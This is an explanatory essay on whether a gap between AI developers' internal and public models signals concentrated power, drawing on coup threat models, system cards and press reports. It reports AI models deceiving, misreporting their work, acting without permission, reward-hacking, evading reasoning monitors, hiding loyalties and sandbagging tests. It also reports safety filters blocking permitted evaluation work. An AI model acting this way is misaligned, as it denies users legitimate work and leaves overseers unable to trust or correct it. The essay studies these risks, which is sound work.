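# The gap between internal and public AI models as a warning sign of concentrated power

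## Internal models, public models and how a gap arises

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A public model is one that anyone can use, free or for a price, with whatever safeguards the developer applies. An internal model is one that its developer or a government uses or tests but has not opened to the public. Because a developer has a new model before anyone else, the best internal model is usually ahead of the best public one. The capability gap is the difference between the two on the same day, on some stated measure. The time lag is how many months ago the best internal model was at the level of today's best public model.

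Some researchers want outsiders to track the gap between internal and public models because they think a wide or lasting gap may be a warning sign that power is becoming concentrated. Whether a gap is such a sign depends partly on how companies make and release models, because a gap can also open for reasons unrelated to power.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, is a good example because Anthropic published a long system card for it that covers most of the stages. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found.

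Work on such a model begins with pretraining. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents and code, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, and normally only the people training it have access. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview substantial further training so that it would act in line with the company's "constitution", a written statement of the values it wants its models to follow. Along the way the company saved snapshots, copies of the model at particular moments. It also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which its researchers used in some tests for dangerous abilities.

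Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. On 24 February it opened an early version for internal use. This overlap between training and use seems to be common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects passages from developers' documents which indicate that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also used internally before release. According to these passages, staff used several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. It is therefore hard to say exactly when an internal model begins to exist.

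Outside testers, including government organisations, then examined Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattack and loss of human control. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. This is a restricted release, in which chosen outside organisations have access but the public does not. Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required it to restrict access. The commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) cites a later post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which he said the company held Mythos back from February to June.

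OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the last stretch before public release more clearly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and restrictions) before they can be used internally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first. Two days later, Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the wider release would start with a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI programme called Daybreak, followed "in the coming days" by subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans and programmers who pay to call the model from their own software. This second step counts as public release, since anyone can buy a subscription.

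A developer keeps working while a model passes through these stages. On 28 August, six days before Astra's release began, OpenAI had already restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. Some gap would therefore exist even at a company that released every model as fast as it could.

### What internal deployment means

Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that made it, for example for research or coding. Researchers disagree about whether the term should also cover models that the public can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it in much the same way.

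Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They care whether a model does privileged work, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own AI research, development or infrastructure. If a model writes the code that trains its successor, the public has an interest in how closely people supervise it, whether or not the model is on sale. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or nearly only, the developer can use.

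Their distinction helps in thinking about the gap because it separates what a model does from who may have it. Anthropic sells the programming tool Claude Code and also uses it on its own software. This is internal deployment in the broad sense, but it doesn't add to the capability gap. An unreleased model that staff only test does add to the gap, even though the company isn't using it for work yet.

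Pistillo points out that a developer's exclusive use of an internal model can be temporary, as when OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, or can last for the model's whole life.

### Two ends of a scale

In practice, the difference between internal and public models is a matter of degree, because insiders and customers can use the same weights and still not have the same system.

Safeguards are the most obvious difference between internal and public models. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top. Staff may use a helpful-only version that complies with any request, which Kwon and Casper describe as frequent practice in research. Stix and colleagues note that safeguards often make a model less capable, so the version without them may also be better at some tasks.

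The gap also depends on tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system may be able to read a company's private code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems, while a customer's chatbot cannot. Employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic reports in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that its staff often gave this model more freedom to act, with less frequent human involvement, than they had given earlier ones.

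Computing power also contributes to the gap, because a model gets further with a problem when it can work for longer or in many copies at once. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for mid-August 2026, when its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. A customer with enough money could presumably buy as much, so this difference depends more on money than on permission.

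A public model's abilities can also vary by user. OpenAI noted that some of the cybersecurity results it published for Astra reflected a special access programme, Daybreak Blue, and not the configuration that ordinary users get. The model therefore had at least two levels of ability, depending on who was using it. Access may vary inside companies as well. Stix and colleagues suggest that it could extend to the whole staff, to selected teams, or only to a handful of leaders or even the chief executive alone, but they had little evidence about which arrangement companies actually use.

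It helps to distinguish the gap between internal and public models from exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use a capability or direct it without limits. Access is less exclusive when a whole company uses an internal model under close supervision than when three executives can instruct it as they please. Access can also be exclusive when the model is public, if only a few people have the version without safeguards.

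### Why developers keep models inside

Safety testing is the reason developers give most prominently for the gap. Testers need time to find out what a model can do, and engineers need time to build filters against the abilities that worry them. This work sometimes takes a long time. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said both companies were struggling to make their strongest unreleased models safe enough for the public. Some people in the field were debating whether to stop releasing the best models and reserve them for internal use.

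A developer may also find its biggest model too expensive to serve to millions of people, because every answer uses computing time and a larger model generally uses more. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its output. The same researcher saw a risk that rivals could distil a public model too, which gives a developer a reason to hold a model back even when serving it would be profitable.

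A model that helps with research is also valuable to its owner as long as competitors lack it. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He claimed it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was boasting publicly about his own company's product, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Stix and colleagues expect this incentive to grow as models take over more of the work of AI researchers, whose labour is the scarcest these companies buy.

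Security can also be a reason for secrecy. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's controls. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concedes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that hiding a model's existence or abilities offers some protection. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney call unreleased models the "crown jewels" that adversaries most want to steal.

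Some reasons for the gap are more mundane. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists the work a release requires: classifiers that screen requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud providers, legal and communications work, and extra training in skills such as making slides, which a company's own researchers do not need. He also thinks that companies may come to fear a political reaction if each new release threatens more jobs.

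Other pressures push companies to release models. Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviewees mentioned the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Even so, of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are the expectations of a small group, so they are evidence of little more than what people in the field find plausible.

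### Power concentration and the use of an indicator

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over others and the usual checks no longer limit that control. Those checks include competitors, courts, voters, and staff who can refuse to go along. A company with a large lead over its competitors has not concentrated power in this sense if the law still binds it and its employees can still stop it. The worry about AI is that very capable internal models might weaken several checks at once. METR made a modest version of this point when it wrote that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use incredibly powerful systems.

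The few people with access to a model that the public cannot use may work for a government rather than a company. The government could train the model itself, obtain a special version from a supplier or take over a developer's project. Stix and colleagues wrote about companies, but noted that many of their concerns would still apply after a merger with a government project. Someone who looks only at companies could therefore miss a capability gap.

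Much of this is invisible to outsiders. Kwon and Casper observe that a released model generates a steady flow of user reports, independent research and press coverage, while a model used only internally generates none unless its owner chooses to disclose something. This is why people are interested in an indicator, a quantity whose changes may warn of something they cannot observe directly.

A household water meter can serve as a warning sign of a leak. If every tap is closed and the dial still turns, water is probably escaping somewhere. The check takes a minute and does not require opening a wall. But the dial does not show where the leak is, and it may be turning only because a toilet cistern is refilling. A still dial does not rule out a leak either, since the pipe may have burst between the street and the meter.

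The capability gap would be an imperfect warning sign of concentrated power. Four months of safety testing can widen it as much as four months of deliberately withholding a model. It can also be close to zero while a few insiders run the public model without its safeguards, because most measures treat the two versions as the same model. Outsiders mostly learn what an internal model can do when the company tells them, and a company that wanted the gap to look smaller could put its best model on sale at a price almost nobody would pay.

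## The case for treating a wide gap as a warning sign

Researchers who want to watch the capability gap know it is an imperfect signal. They want to watch it anyway because a small group with sole access to a very capable model might be able to take power over everyone else, and people outside that group might get no better warning.

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how one person or a small group could seize control of a state using AI that surpasses the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No such system existed at the time, though the paper noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought one plausible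 within five or ten years.

### Exclusive access as a route to power

A coup today needs many soldiers to follow the plotters and many officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the heads of the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. AI that could do these people's jobs would weaken that check.

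The paper describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to take power. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could train a hidden loyalty to one person into a system, and tests might fail to catch it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities that help with taking power. The first two are dangerous mainly once armies and governments have come to rely on AI, whereas exclusive access could be dangerous earlier. Exclusive access also bears most directly on the gap between internal and public models.

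The argument about exclusive access starts from the fact that a company can run many copies of a model it has trained. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford millions or even billions of copies, if the copies used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Each copy would work around the clock, and if it also thought ten times faster than a person, it would do about a month of human thinking in a day.

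Whoever directs such a workforce can use it to try to seize power. The copies could design autonomous weapons without a staff of engineers who might alert the authorities. They could hack and take control of the state's existing military robots. They could also help with a more ordinary coup, or with a slow erosion of democracy, by planning strategy, writing propaganda and finding weak points in a constitution. The plotters would not have to outgun the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

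Forethought accepts that if all sides had the same abilities, they could keep each other in check and a takeover would still be hard. On this view, the danger comes mostly from the difference between what a small group and everyone else can do, which is the best reason to watch the gap as well as the ability of the strongest model.

The strength of this argument depends on the ability in question. Claude Mythos Preview's abilities showed that AI cyber offence is no longer hypothetical. Political strategy is much more speculative, and the paper says it is unclear how much of an advantage AI will have over people there. A model could be excellent at writing code and still give a would-be dictator no better advice than a good political consultant would.

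### Concentration between AI projects and within them

Forethought distinguishes concentration between AI projects, where one or two pull far ahead of the rest, from concentration within a project, where a few people get abilities that their colleagues lack.

AI development was already somewhat concentrated in a few projects by April 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. The paper argued that the number of leading projects would probably shrink further, because the cost of developing the best models was growing about 2.5 times each year and because governments might merge projects for security. It also argued that the first project to automate AI research might leave its competitors far behind. With a large enough lead, that project could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on rivals or even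 sabotage them.

They also list evidence against this. In a dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appeared between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. The computing needed for any given level of performance was also falling by a factor of three each year, so less wealthy developers could often match the leaders' abilities one or two years later. They consider these points weaker than their own, but the second is serious. If followers keep catching up at that speed, a lead is dangerous only if a year or two is long enough to do something irreversible with it.

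This is why the speed of progress matters so much to them. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would deliver as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the usual, a four-month lead would be as large as the difference between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic, and ChatGPT. Davidson's figure is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened, so it explains their concern better than it predicts what will happen.

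Power concentrates differently within a project. The paper predicts that companies will limit what their own employees can use as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption from both the limits and monitoring, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk. A head of state could demand the same for national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them.

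Senior people also decide who gets computing power, which can matter as much as access to the model. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when it got more computing time per problem. An executive who could assign most of a company's chips to his own questions would in effect have a better model than his staff. Automating AI research would make the imbalance worse, because a company whose AI systems build the next model no longer needs to give its human researchers access. The company would also lose the researchers who might have objected.

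These two kinds of concentration look different from outside. The capability gap widens when a project pulls ahead and keeps its models to itself, but it doesn't change when an executive takes a model away from his own staff, because the best internal model is still as good as it was.

Forethought would also leave some wide gaps in place. It worries that terrorists or hostile states could use dangerous abilities if everyone had them, so it does not want developers to publish, say, a model that excels at military research. It wants several independent bodies to oversee the development and use of such a model. A wide gap between that model and the public ones would be compatible with Forethought's advice, provided that no single actor controlled the model.

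### Power that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues argue that a company could make very rapid gains in AI, and acquire this sort of power, without anyone outside noticing. People have been able to follow AI progress by testing released models and watching companies build data centres. But a company that improves an internal model mainly through better software may not need noticeably more chips.

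Outsiders might see some signs of the gains. A company that moved most of its chips from customers to research might have to raise prices or ration its products, and people would ask why. But they would be guessing from indirect evidence, and an ordinary chip shortage would look much the same.

Stix and colleagues argue that this power might also escape the usual limits. A company with a huge workforce of AI systems could out-compete human-run firms in almost any industry. Regulators tend to react slowly, and unions lose their leverage over an employer that needs few workers. The company could gain political influence without planning to, if governments came to depend on its AI for intelligence, military or policy advice. The paper also describes an executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted use of a new model, at first for harmless reasons, and gradually turns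 it to personal ends. Unlike most corporate abuse, this might require no help from subordinates and leave no paper trail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains why a company might want to hide such a model. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a new capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors who redouble their efforts, and authorities who might shut them down. He compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because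 they feared it would cut their funding.

Kokotajlo thinks the company's leaders would tell the White House, however, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group would choose which concerns to take seriously. They would also decide questions such as whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. If they wrongly believed that the AI shared their goals, the result could be catastrophic. If they were right, they would have unprecedented power, and even well-meaning people might be tempted to use it. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

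Kokotajlo used to believe openness would make things worse by encouraging a race. He changed his mind because he decided that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would find out anyway, as Stalin did about the bomb. He now wants the public to know what the best systems can do, without giving everyone the weights. He says he is not confident in the argument, and notes that secrecy might fail if AGI had to learn from millions of customers.

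His prediction of secrecy does not fit what happened in 2026 very well. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke openly about Mythos Preview and Astra before the public could use them. But neither model was AGI, and in both cases the announcement may have helped the company win customers or shape regulation. A company could have less reason to announce a model whose main value lay in research that competitors didn't know about.

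### What outsiders lose

A wide gap could matter even if nobody intends to seize power, because people outside the leading company may need its best models to keep that company in check. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, calls this the "model access gap" and focuses on outside evaluators, safety researchers, and people who build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

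Evaluators need strong models partly because AI does a growing share of their work. The post predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and that this delay will put outsiders at a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up. It cites a model by the AI Futures Project in which internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold in February 2029, while AI from three months earlier would speed it up only 9-fold. The post acknowledges that this comparison probably exaggerates outsiders' disadvantage, since much of their work is not software research, but suggests that equal access could still be worth more to outside organisations than ten times their present staff.

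The discussion below the post contains more direct evidence. The post includes a guess that safeguards were not yet getting in outsiders' way, but a researcher replied that cybersecurity filters had recently been "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems that people cannot fully trust. A Forethought researcher who had used Anthropic's model Fable for about five days reported that its filters fairly often blocked requests to review documents and think through strategy. Another participant reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not use Fable without its strict filters on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions to test before release. These individual forum accounts cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that evaluators may not be able to use the abilities they need to examine,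 even when a model is on sale.

Defenders have a similar problem, because someone with a better model may find a flaw before they fix it. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share powerful cyber abilities with the people who secure critical systems before sharing them with others. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview roughly followed this pattern, though it left a wide gap between internal and public models.

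The post leaves out trailing developers, arguing that they have their own models and that giving them a competitor's best model raises awkward problems. Forethought gives a reason to care about them anyway. Developers with similar abilities can check one another's models for hidden loyalties, and a government can buy from several of them and have the systems monitor each other. If one developer is far ahead, nobody else may know enough to audit its work. A commenter on the post adds that most good safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, and that even its own safety staff might lose access to its best models.

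### The research loop and the evidence from 2026

Much of this case depends on how fast a lead can grow. The main reason to expect fast growth is AI research automation, the use of AI models to build better ones. A developer uses its best internal model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. This helps it produce a better model sooner, which then does the same work and speeds up the next round. A competitor that can only buy the public model has to do its research with a weaker tool. The gap between internal and public models can therefore cause future gaps.

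In a worked example, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third as much computing to train a model of the same ability. If efficiency today is E₀, efficiency after t years is E₀ × 3ᵗ. If AI researchers raised the yearly factor from three to nine, efficiency would instead be E₀ × 9ᵗ. The company would then make a year's progress at the old rate in six months, because 9ᵗ = 3 when t = ½. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles, because nine is three squared and each calendar year therefore brings two years of ordinary gains.

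A steady doubling would be important, but an explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Suppose a software advance makes AI twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If these researchers find the next doubling in less time than the last one took, progress accelerates and sustains itself without any new chips or staff. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, each doubling takes longer, and progress again depends on money, hardware and people.

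The best evidence on which case applies comes from September 2026. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The rise is large even if the exact number is unreliable. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. In a paper published the same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

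These findings are more compatible than they may seem. If the 26% measured time and Claude finished its share instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research should therefore not necessarily expect its pace to double.

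The evidence therefore counts against the claim that a runaway loop had begun by September 2026, and the worked example remains hypothetical if Anthropic's measure of pace is comparable. The evidence does not count against more modest predictions, such as the forecast by Kokotajlo and others, cited by Stix and colleagues, that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. A company could reach that without doubling its pace. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also does not suggest that the effect has stopped growing. Anthropic's data describe only one company, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement because they lack the internal models and the records of how staff use them.

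### Which premises the warning sign needs

People can sensibly treat a wide gap as a warning sign without believing that anyone at an AI company wants to stage a coup. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and a wide gap could be part of one. Forethought also thinks that the danger would remain if several companies had similar abilities, but would be much worse if one company led the others.

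A wide gap is a warning sign even if AGI doesn't arrive soon, because superhuman cyber offence alone could give a small group a dangerous advantage while models were still mediocre at other things. A lasting gap doesn't require a self-sustaining research loop, since a company or government could create one by refusing to release its best models. The gap can also be a warning sign when the company is open about it, as with Mythos Preview, which everyone knew the public could not use.

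The argument is harder to make without three other premises. The better model must give its users some real control over other people, not just a better product. Outsiders must be unable to compensate with older models, greater numbers or the law. A few people must be able to direct the model without effective supervision. The gap does not directly measure any of these conditions.

Stix and colleagues worry about a company whose progress nobody outside can see, but such a company could hide the gap as easily as its progress. Forethought imagines executives who tell a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests. An indicator based on a company's own figures would therefore work best for companies that were already fairly honest. For other companies, it would be of little use without independent access to internal models.

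If the research loop did become self-sustaining, people would also have less time to react. Davidson estimates that a company could make three years of ordinary progress in four months, so a figure published once a year might come too late to help.

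## The case that the gap is small or justified

Some people doubt that a wide capability gap signals danger because they expect competition to keep the gap small and brief. Others accept that it may become wide, but think a developer is right to hold back a model it cannot make safe. These arguments are in tension, because competition strong enough to force the release of every capable model will also force the release of some that should have been withheld.

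### Why competition might keep the gap small

Competition and the need for revenue may push AI companies to release their best models. A startup founder, one of the AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, thought that people overestimate how likely companies are to keep their best models secret. The founder said that holding a model back is expensive, and that companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year must show investors growing revenue. A company that keeps its best model to itself may also lose customers to a rival that sells a slightly worse one.

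This pressure can narrow the gap even if most developers would rather wait, because the gap is measured against the best public model, whoever made it. If three developers have about equally good models and two hold theirs back, the third can win their customers by selling its own, and the other two then have little advantage left to protect. A wide gap can last only if all the leading developers hold back together or one of them is far ahead.

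Knowledge also spreads without permission when staff change employers, spies steal secrets, or researchers in different places have the same idea. In three of the 25 interviews, people raised doubts of this kind about whether a company could keep its advantage even if it tried. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders by a gap that researchers usually measure in months.

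Another commercial reason to sell is that AI companies know little about most other industries. A researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives" for AI developers to trade with the rest of the world for this reason. A drug company, for example, may find uses for a model that its developer would not think of, and pay for access to it.

Leaks and boasting help this argument less than they seem to, because they reduce the secrecy that worries Kokotajlo without narrowing the gap. Mills reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Such announcements show that a company has a better model than it sells, and they may attract investors and recruits, but they don't let anyone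 else use the model.

The same is true of some more deliberate disclosures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of the company's pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more important.

### What AI researchers expected

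Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed did not expect competition to win out. The team invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written relevant papers, eight came through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies and nonprofits.

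The interviewer asked what organisations would do with AI that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers. Three of the six thought it would vary by company. Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

Field and colleagues also counted the transcripts in which each reason came up:

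| Reasons to keep research-capable models internal | Transcripts | Reasons to release them | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Fear of copying or misuse | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of outside customers' expertise | 4 |
| | | Knowledge spreads anyway | 3 |

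The same person could mention reasons on both sides, so these counts can't be read as votes. But they show that the researchers had thought about the commercial argument. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews and only four people expected public release, so at least six people who discussed the pressure did not think it would be enough to bring about release.

The argument about computing power most directly challenges the argument from competition. A former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If every chip brought that return, using chips to serve customers would be a poor use of them. But the return probably falls as a company adds chips, because it runs the best experiments first. A company that stopped selling access would also have trouble paying for its chips. Most companies would therefore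 probably use their chips for both research and customers, but it is unclear how good a model they would let customers have.

The seven mentions of government intervention are weaker evidence for a small gap than they may seem. One researcher thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself, while others imagined transparency rules, evaluations and compulsory access for government agencies. But giving an agency access would not give the public access, and Field and colleagues note that interviewees who spoke of internal models generally meant models withheld from the public, not necessarily from the government.

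The study has some weaknesses as a forecast. The sample was not random, and the first author alone developed the categories for the reasons. Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the interviewees by position, and nobody measured whether a second human reader would have agreed with the first author's coding. The abstract also reports that 17 of the 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That is more than the ten who expected secrecy and the six with complicated answers combined, so the two figures must rest on different ways of sorting the answers. Depending on the count, between 40% and 68% of the group expected some form of secrecy.

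One release has since gone against the majority view. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was the company's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Field and colleagues had asked about systems able to contribute meaningfully to the development of leading AI models, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to qualify. A week after its release, however, Mills's sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Some interviewees had imagined a similar arrangement, in which companies sold weaker models and kept the strongest for themselves. Competition may force developers to sell models that are good at research, but not their best ones.

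### Delays and the speed of progress

In January 2025, someone in an online forum predicted that companies would use models only internally for longer periods. A commenter replied that there was no sign of such a trend so far, and that delays before release had if anything stayed the same or become shorter.

The evidence was thin. The commenter put the time from the end of GPT-4's pretraining to its release at seven months. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a remark by Dario Amodei that the model had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Amodei did not make clear which of the two versions of Sonnet he meant. One had come out seven months before his remark and the other three months before, so the delay could have been anything from two to nine months, which may be shorter than, equal to or longer than GPT-4's. The comment was also written before cases such as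 Claude Mythos Preview.

The commenter also noted that delays of constant length would not stop the capability gap from growing if AI speeds up AI research. This matters more for the argument from competition, because competition may limit how long a company can wait before it releases a model, but not how much better the next internal model can become in the meantime. Someone who accepts that argument could therefore still expect the capability gap to widen.

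### Holding a model back as caution

The argument from caution can justify a wide gap. A developer can monitor what an internal model does, limit its tools and switch it off. Once millions of people can use the model, the developer has much less control over what happens, and withdrawing it will not undo any harm already done. If outsiders treated every wide gap as suspicious, they might penalise developers that test carefully and reward those that release quickly.

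OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. It cancelled the release on 28 September because the model had done poorly in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

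The same training had also made the model less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before it has finished a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. A developer that trains a model to push through obstacles may also train it to push through the limits its user has set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment is particularly high when it releases a model to users.

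This looks like real caution, because OpenAI gave up a new product just before its annual developer conference, where it had announced products in the past. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep GPT-6.1 Astra for themselves, since a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a liability to its owner too.

The gap did not last long, at least for this model. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. So far this fits the argument from caution, in which tests find a fault, the company works on it, and the public gets a better model later, in this case by about seven weeks.

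OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but outsiders would need OpenAI's scores for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to know. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, and noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This doesn't prove that OpenAI released the model too early, but a company under such commercial pressure might accept a weaker fix than it otherwise would.

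Mills's report of 24 November suggests that some delays could last much longer. According to her sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models, which were difficult or even impossible to control in tests. One reason was that reinforcement learning, a training method, rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at winning those rewards by cheating. Another was that the most advanced models showed less of their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, so the people checking them could not rely on what they read.

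Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, because the sources were anonymous and the models are secret. But OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with them. In some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a public model has these problems, stronger internal models plausibly have worse versions of them.

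Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who understood the consequences of release feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These people agree with the argument from competition that commercial pressure narrows the gap, but they worry that the gap will be too small because companies will release models that should stay internal.

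Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders benefit through products. Business Today, summarising Mills's report, describes limited access through applications for business, science and mathematics. A chemist could get the best model's help with chemistry but could not direct it freely. This might prevent a lot of misuse and still spread some of the benefits. But the company would still have exclusive access to the full model, which is the situation Forethought worries about.

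### What Anthropic's reply changes

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

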